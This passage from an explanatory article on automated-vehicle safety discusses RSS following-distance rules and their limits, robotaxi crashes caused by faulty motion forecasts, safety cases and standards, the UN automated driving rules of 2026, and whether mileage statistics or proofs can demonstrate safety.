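Comparing the two stopping points is enough if the front car brakes harder than the rear one, so that B > b. After the cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower than the rear one, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the beginning or at the end.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 s to react, accelerates at 2 m/s² while it reacts, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². RSS then requires a gap of 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or 40.4 metres, and the two-second rule taught in driving lessons gives 40 metres. At 30 m/s, RSS requires 79.1 metres and the two-second rule gives 60.

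The no-collision argument resembles the one for a safety filter with braking as its backup. A situation is *dangerous* when the gap is smaller than d. Once it becomes dangerous, the rear car may accelerate by at most a for the time ρ, and must then brake by at least b until the gap is large enough again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not start while the situation is dangerous. When the danger begins, the gap is still d, which by definition is enough for this response, so no collision occurs before the rear car regains a safe gap or stops. The same reasoning applies the next time the situation becomes dangerous. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of RSS for movement along the lane, checked with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

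When several cars are nearby, the automated car calculates its permitted acceleration with respect to each one and stays within the strictest limit. Other rules cover reckless cut-ins, right of way, limited visibility and evasive manoeuvres. No rule can prevent every crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim only for a car that never causes an accident.

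### How reasonable are the limits?

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap is 45.4 metres. A rear car that kept 40.4 metres and did the minimum that RSS requires would hit it at 6.3 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car can't know the front car's true braking limit. Allowing for unlimited braking would mean treating every car ahead as if it were stationary, which requires 65.4 metres in the example and would disrupt normal traffic. The researchers want regulators to set the values.

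Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined these limits in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, which came from a joint project with Intel, whose test cars used RSS. Better tyres or brakes can raise the front car's limit, and wet or overheated brakes can lower the rear car's. Slopes, curves and friction also affect braking, and they may change while the cars are slowing down. If the rear car is on ice and brakes at only 1 m/s², while the front car has already reached dry road and brakes at 8 m/s², the required gap rises from 40.4 to 206 metres. A car that never allows for such differences can crash despite following the rules, but always allowing for them would make it useless.

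One way to make safety proofs less conservative is to divide the operational design domain into many small parts, such as dry and level road below a certain speed, and to prove safety in each with its own limits. The car may still misidentify which part it is in, so the overall safety guarantee remains probabilistic.

Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can require too short a distance when the follower has better brakes than the car ahead. Suppose the rear car drives at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car drives at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The formula requires 25.3 metres between them, but the rear car closes 26.9 metres before it slows to the front car's speed. If it starts at the required distance, it therefore hits the front car while both are moving, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. The original proof excludes this case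 by assuming that the front car brakes harder. Software that applies the formula to any pair of cars needs the corrected version.

Pedestrians are harder to handle with fixed limits. A car at 10 m/s with the same reaction time and braking needs three seconds to stop, even if it doesn't accelerate first, and in that time someone can walk 4.5 metres. A car that allowed for this could never pass a busy pavement at 10 m/s. To do so, a car has to assume that people on the pavement will stay there unless something suggests otherwise, and judging when something does again requires a forecast.

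*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that RSS can't guarantee its first rule, not to hit anyone from behind, if perception misses the car ahead. IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers should consider, doesn't cover perception or prediction errors. According to its working group's page, the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the overall system.

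Under RSS, a driver who departs from the prescribed response is responsible for a resulting collision. According to *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), this gives problematic results when the departure helped other road users. This objection matters for legal liability, but it doesn't affect the no-collision proof.

### Forecasts that failed on the road

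On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash explains that the software used an object's class to estimate its probable path and intention. Fortune (2019), citing the NTSB's findings, reported that the radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification repeatedly. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact.

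In Tempe, the forecast wrongly assumed that the pedestrian's classification would stay stable, and the designers had not considered pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph and had around 110 metres to stop when its radar first detected her. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and moderate braking of 4 m/s², it could have stopped in about 60 metres. A rule that ignored her class and reacted to an object moving sideways towards the lane might have saved her.

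Five years later, on 23 March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco drove into the back of an articulated city bus at about 10 mph. Cruise explained that the bus's rear section had blocked the car's view of the front section. The software wrongly assumed that both sections move alike, so it kept forecasting the whole bus's movement from the front section it could no longer see, and braked too late for the rear section directly ahead. The car had detected the rear of the bus, so a following-distance rule that used this measurement directly would have made it brake earlier. Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles.

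Waymo's February 2024 recall also concerned a vehicle in two parts. In December 2023, two of its robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes. Waymo found that the software had predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because the two trucks persistently pointed in different directions. The software had assumed that a vehicle's motion fits its orientation, which is nearly always true. The second crash shows why errors within a fleet are not independent, since every car runs the same software and will make the same error in predicting the truck's motion.

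Another driver's reaction to a robotaxi may have contributed to the failure in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, when an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car. No one was injured. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a car that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue, and plan a path that left no time to correct the mistake. According to Carrier Management (2025), the robotaxi had slowed and steered to the right, while the other car stopped to yield to it.

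The assumption here was that a car moving forward would keep moving. It was reasonable to expect that the car might either continue or stop, so planning for only one outcome was a more serious mistake than predicting the wrong one. The planner that Bouzidi and colleagues tested addresses this kind of error by delaying its choice until the situation is clearer. Zoox updated all 270 affected vehicles within nine days of the crash.

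Some recalls do not involve a wrong forecast. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns a stopped robotaxi that could lose track of a person lying next to it and drive off.

Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. According to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Zoox stated in another 2025 recall that its software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked unnecessarily hard. In one incident in Zoox's chronology, a test car braked hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle that was accelerating to overtake hit the car from behind. The basic RSS rule makes the motorcyclist responsible for keeping a safe distance. The car could therefore follow that rule and still contribute to a crash that a better forecast of the cyclist would have prevented.

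## Safety cases, standards and road statistics for automated vehicles

Most of the road failures in the previous section came from a false assumption about how others would move. A proof based on the same assumption would have been just as wrong. Engineers therefore have to check the assumptions separately, for the roads and weather in which the car will drive. They write up this check in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear plants and offshore platforms had safety cases long before cars did.

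HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) proposes that developers submit a safety case to the regulator. It would describe the vehicles and where they operate, and contain the safety analysis, the test results and an account of how the company manages safety. It would also contain the safety argument, which explains why this evidence together supports the claims.

A theorem can serve as one step of the safety argument. It proves that the car stays safe if certain assumptions hold, so the argument also needs evidence that they hold in the operational design domain. The assumptions may stop holding after approval, for example when the tyres wear down or a city repaints its lanes.

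### A worked example

For example, a filter might have to stop a car before it hits a stationary object in its lane. The car drives at 15 m/s, needs up to 0.3 seconds to start braking (including the wait for the filter's next check), and then decelerates at 6 m/s² or more. It travels up to 4.5 metres before it brakes and up to 18.75 metres while braking. If the measured distance can be up to a metre too long, the filter has to brake when the measurement falls to 24.25 metres. This short calculation proves that the car stops in time if the assumed limits on delay, deceleration and measurement error hold, but collecting evidence that they hold takes much longer.

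| Assumption | Evidence for the operational design domain |
|---|---|
| The sensors report every object in the lane from at least 25 metres away | test recordings of every kind of object, in the worst light and weather permitted |
| The reported distance is at most 1 metre too long | comparison with surveyed distances, also with dirty or misaligned sensors |
| Braking starts within 0.3 seconds | worst-case timing analysis of the software, and brake measurements in the cold and at low voltage |
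| The car decelerates by at least 6 m/s² | brake tests with worn tyres, a full load, wet roads and the steepest permitted slope |
| The object doesn't move towards the car | a limit on the roads allowed, or a separate filter for oncoming traffic |
| No other command releases the brakes | code review and tests with deliberately injected faults |

If wet leaves reduce the deceleration to 4 m/s², the car can hit the object at 8.7 m/s. This does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover that road. The safety case therefore also needs evidence that the car recognises such a surface and slows down in advance.

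If an assumption holds in all of n independent trials, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It follows because an assumption that fails in a fraction p of trials has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of showing no failure in n trials, and this drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. To show at that confidence that the sensors miss fewer than one object in 100,000, engineers need about 300,000 different approaches to objects without a miss.

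Combining the rows makes this harder because the failure rates add up. If each of the six assumptions fails in at most one approach in 100,000, the conclusion can fail in up to six in 100,000. The uncertainty in the test results adds up too, so six claims with 95% confidence each give only 70% confidence that all six are true. Raising that to 95% requires about 480,000 approaches per assumption. Some rows don't need statistics. A verifier can prove that the software contains no command that releases the brakes, and a timing analysis can cover every path through the code.

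A safety case can also mislead the people who write it. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that its safety case had missed the danger, and that a general belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who are asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A developer can partly counter this by asking a separate team to find the conditions under which an automated car would crash.

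### What the standards require of a learned component

The six documents that developers of automated cars cite most often divide the work between them, and none requires a proof of closed-loop stability.

ISO 26262 (2018) covers malfunctions, such as a short circuit in the steering computer. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the harm could occur, and how well a driver could control the hazard. The rating determines how strict the development process must be. The standard recommends formal verification for some software at the two highest ratings but doesn't require it. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) says its working group first wrote guidance only for the safety case that ISO 26262 requires, and has since moved on to cars with high and full automation.

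ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a camera network that mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking works as built but is not capable enough for the road. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such errors, reduce the known ones and argue that few unknown ones remain. The SAE paper *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes these two standards as insufficient for self-driving cars and presents UL 4600 and ISO 5083 as complements to them.

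UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists many hazards and common mistakes that a safety case has to address. It calls for an independent assessment of the case but leaves the choice of evidence to the developer. For a learned component, the case has to cover the training data and the component's behaviour in unusual situations. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing and testing the whole automated vehicle, so it applies to a learned component mainly through the requirements that the vehicle's design places on it.

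ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is specifically about AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, justify their choice of data, analyse the causes of errors and keep monitoring after release. With AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published at the University of York in 2021, developers use similar work to build a safety argument in six stages. They define the component's role, set its safety requirements, justify the data, justify the training, verify the model on separate data and check it again inside the complete system.

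Whether testing catches the toy car's bad model depends on the requirements its developers set. The software that uses b = 0.5 contains no fault of the kind ISO 26262 covers, and the model passes if the developers require a prediction error below 0.005 on test data. They could instead derive the requirement from the stability of the closed loop. A controller with the gain k = 2/b̂ is stable exactly when the estimate b̂ lies between two thirds of the true b and twice the true b. An estimate of 0.5 for a true value of 1 then fails, and so does a dataset that can't distinguish 0.5 from 1. Developers can therefore use the stability proof to find the right number to test, even if they never show the proof to an assessor.

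The data stage could also have exposed the problem. The recordings contained actions of up to 0.01, but the controller applied −4. Under ISO/PAS 8800 or AMLAS, someone should have had to explain why the small actions were representative. But neither document prescribes a formula for coverage, and a developer could easily give a plausible but wrong justification.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva voted for the first worldwide rules on cars that drive themselves. The rules are in two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN Regulations bind the countries that apply them, such as Japan and the EU members, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical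 Regulations are templates that countries such as the United States, China and Canada may adopt in their own law. Both texts cover systems that perform the entire driving task in their operational design domain, including those that can hand control back to a person.

The car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and the manufacturer must show this in a safety case. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests. This approach suits a car with learned components, because a manufacturer can tune a network to any fixed list of tests. It also gives assessors more discretion, so two authorities could judge the same case differently.

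The rules give no numerical definition of the careful human driver. According to a clarification that the drafting group discussed in July, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, this driver is a general concept, and manufacturers are expected to explain how they determine and apply it.

The manufacturer also has other duties, according to a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones on Mondaq. It needs an audited *safety management system*, a set of procedures for finding and handling risks throughout the car's life, which must also extend to suppliers. It has to test in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads. After launch, it must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain. Reports of driving outside the domain are particularly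 useful to anyone who relies on a proof, because they usually mean that an assumption no longer holds.

Developers need separate evidence that a simulation matches the real vehicle. In a simulator that uses the learned model with b = 0.5, the controller u = −4x would succeed in all of a million runs, but a single run on a test track would show that it fails. The draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) summarises therefore includes a framework for assessing whether a simulation is credible. A developer would have to compare simulated and real runs for the actions the controller actually takes.

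The rules are also based on the assumption that the car doesn't learn while it drives. Bennett Jones uses the heading "Prohibition on self-modifying AI", but writes only that the framework "assumes" the software does no learning in the vehicle that changes its driving in real time. The wording mattered to the industry, since CLEPA and OICA asked in *ADS* (2025) for clarification of the draft's statement on AI. The assumption simplifies approval because the car on the road runs the software that the assessors examined. However, it is unclear how the assumption applies to adaptive controllers. A car that re-estimates tyre grip every second changes its braking as a result. Most engineers would call that estimation, though the equations can be the same as those for learning.

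UN experts held in 2022 that when a manufacturer issues a new version of AI software relevant to the approval, that version needs approval itself (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). A Dutch paper of October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, proposes that authorities assess the company's processes for data, testing and change control, so that they don't have to re-approve each model update. This is practical for companies that update often, but the quality of a company's processes is indirect evidence about any one model.

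The requirements that Inside Global Tech and Bennett Jones list do not include a stability proof. A related amendment allows manufacturers to demonstrate "stability performance" in the safety case, but it concerns the existing rules on heavy-vehicle braking and electronic stability control, which keep a vehicle from skidding or rolling over. A car can meet those rules and still weave out of its lane because its steering controller is unstable in Lyapunov's sense.

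Several questions remain open for the next phase of drafting. In October, Japan asked for work on end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce. The United Kingdom pointed out in September that Regulation No. 185 contains requirements with no matching provision for assessment. Canada proposed requiring the car to select a suitable place to stop, such as the shoulder or a parking spot, as well as try to reach it. This proposal bears on the fallback problem discussed earlier. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning and warns against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.

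### When the rules take effect

Press reports gave different dates for the rules' entry into force, and neither is right for Regulation No. 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to be in force after roughly a month, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gave late July 2026.

The United Nations (2026) treaty notice, dated 30 July 2026, still lists No. 185 as a draft. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of adoption, about 30 January 2027 at the earliest. Such a gap between approval and entry into force is normal. Four other UN Regulations that the forum approved in March 2026 were expected to take effect on 20 October, about seven months later.

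The effective date matters less for Regulation No. 26, because no manufacturer has to comply until a country writes the text into its own law. Under its treaty, a global technical regulation normally enters the UN's registry on the day of the vote. This is consistent with All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which reported before the vote that the regulation would take effect immediately. Bennett Jones expected it to take about a month.

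The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving systems. In January, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft of No. 26 to help shape the American position. On 31 July it opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. Comments are due by 31 July 2027. EU rules from 2022 already require a safety management system, checks of the simulation tools and reports of data from cars in use.

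### How many miles are enough?

Road statistics can be used to assess a fleet's safety without a list of assumptions. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n deaths per mile, with 95% confidence. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with the same confidence, that its death rate is no higher.

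Even a fleet that is safer than human drivers can fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a death, a fleet twice as safe has a 22% chance, and a fleet ten times as safe has about a 75% chance. If one death occurs, the fleet needs about 474 million miles in total to support the same conclusion.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016). They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. Estimating the fleet's own rate to within 20% would require observing nearly 100 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. They concluded that developers can't show safety by test driving alone before the cars go on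 sale.

The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its driverless cars had driven 127 million miles by September 2025. At a rate of one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have a 28% chance of driving that far without a death. Deaths are therefore still too rare to show whether the cars are safer than human drivers, so researchers look at more common events.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) at Waymo compared the company's crash rates over 56.7 million miles in four cities with those of human drivers in the same areas (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*). They found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. The 95% interval for the last figure runs from 39% to 99%, which implies that there were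 few such crashes, but even a 39% reduction would be substantial.

A second comparison uses insurance claims. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles. Because liability claims depend on who was at fault, this comparison also addresses the criticism that crash counts include collisions in which a robotaxi was hit while stopped at a light.

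### Objections to the comparisons

Waymo employees took part in both studies, and the company supplied the mileage. Outsiders can check part of the result because US developers have to report crashes to NHTSA, but they can't easily verify the mileage used to calculate the crash rates.

The human crash rate is uncertain because police never hear of many minor crashes. NHTSA researchers estimate that 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported, and Kusano and colleagues raise the human injury rate to allow for this. If the rate needed no such correction, a reported reduction of 80% would shrink to 71%, so rejecting the correction would not by itself overturn the result.

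Newer cars are another possible explanation, because they brake better than the average car and often have automatic emergency braking. Di Lillo and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with recent models only, and the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

The average driver may be the wrong standard, because averages include drunk and exhausted drivers, whereas the UN standard is a competent and careful driver. In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the conflict ahead. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model driver prevented 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software prevented 75%. This margin is far smaller than in the road statistics, and the developer ran the simulation, so the result is weak support for the claim that the car drives more safely than a careful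 human.

The record also covers only the roads and software in use at the time. The 56.7 million miles were driven on ordinary streets, and Waymo began offering passengers motorway trips in November 2025. The earlier record doesn't measure how the cars perform at motorway speeds, where braking distances are longer and errors can do more harm.

Software changes raise the same issue. If a company drives 20 million miles between major releases, the rule of three can at best bound the death rate of any one release at 15 per 100 million miles. Adding the miles of earlier releases is reasonable if the new one is no worse, but the miles don't show that. The safety case should therefore include an argument for it based on tests. The rule of three also treats miles as independent, which they aren't when a whole fleet shares one error, as in the Phoenix tow-truck crashes.

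### Should regulators require proofs?

Those who would rely on road records argue that waiting also leads to deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) models the introduction of automated cars over several decades. In most of its scenarios, introducing the cars when they are only 10% safer than the average driver saves more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued in the New York Times in December 2025 that Waymo's results should be treated like those of a medical trial that doctors end early because the benefit is so clear. Doctors often accept a treatment based on trial results while its mechanism is still poorly understood.

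Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who developed the RSS rules described earlier, object that statistics can't demonstrate the level of safety they think the public will demand. They assume that people will accept automated cars only if the cars are about a thousand times safer than human drivers, meaning one fatal accident per billion hours of driving. Testing this would take around 30 billion miles, and they argue that every change to the planning software would require new data, because other drivers react to the car's new behaviour.

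In one approach, engineers prove that the planner never causes an accident and use statistics only for perception. To reduce the testing, they combine sensing systems that fail independently. If a camera system and a radar system each miss a danger once in 10,000 hours, both miss it at the same time once in 100 million hours, and engineers can test each with about 30,000 hours of driving. But independence is an assumption. If 1% of the failures have a common cause, such as heavy snow, the joint rate is about one in a million hours, a hundred times higher than with independent failures.

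The standard reply to demands for proof predates automated cars. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can cover an abstract program but never the physical machine that runs it. The toy car with 5% weaker steering in an earlier section illustrates his point. Defenders of proofs can answer that theorems state their assumptions for this reason, and that engineers can measure steering strength far more easily than a death rate. This answer works well for brakes and steering but badly for camera images and pedestrians at the kerb, because nobody knows how to write those assumptions in a form that a test could check.

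Requiring a stability proof for the complete car would currently exclude every robotaxi, since no one has published such a proof for a system that drives from camera images in city traffic. If the injury figures are even roughly right, that requirement would lead to more deaths. It seems more sensible to require developers to prove properties of the simple parts, such as a braking filter, and support the rest with tests and road data.

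Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed why evidence from design and proof still matters when there is a road record. Someone who knows only that a system has run for t hours without failure should give it about even odds of surviving another t hours. Prior evidence improves these odds. Suppose that proofs and tests justify 90% confidence that a fleet causes one death per billion miles, and that the remaining 10% is assigned to a rate of 20 per billion, twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability of the higher rate falls from 10% to 1.6%. This takes far fewer than 300 million miles, but the result depends on the initial 90%, which is a judgement.

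Regulators can also learn more from each mile driven by monitoring the assumptions directly. A paper that the European Commission submitted to the UN drafting group in October 2026 examines *safety performance indicators*, measurements such as the distance to the car ahead that may warn of danger before a crash. In recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, a randomly chosen crash ranked as more dangerous by this distance than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. For time to collision, the figure was 83%. Human drivers crash for different reasons than software does, so the indicators need the same test on automated cars.

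Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles and the braking filter intervenes once every 1,000 miles. If the car decelerates at 6 m/s² or more in all 10,000 interventions, there is 95% confidence that the assumption of at least 6 m/s² fails in fewer than about 0.03% of interventions. Driving the same distance without a death would only show that the death rate is below about 30 per 100 million miles, a limit far above the human rate. However, the braking data test only an assumption that someone wrote down, while crash counts also include crashes that nobody foresaw.
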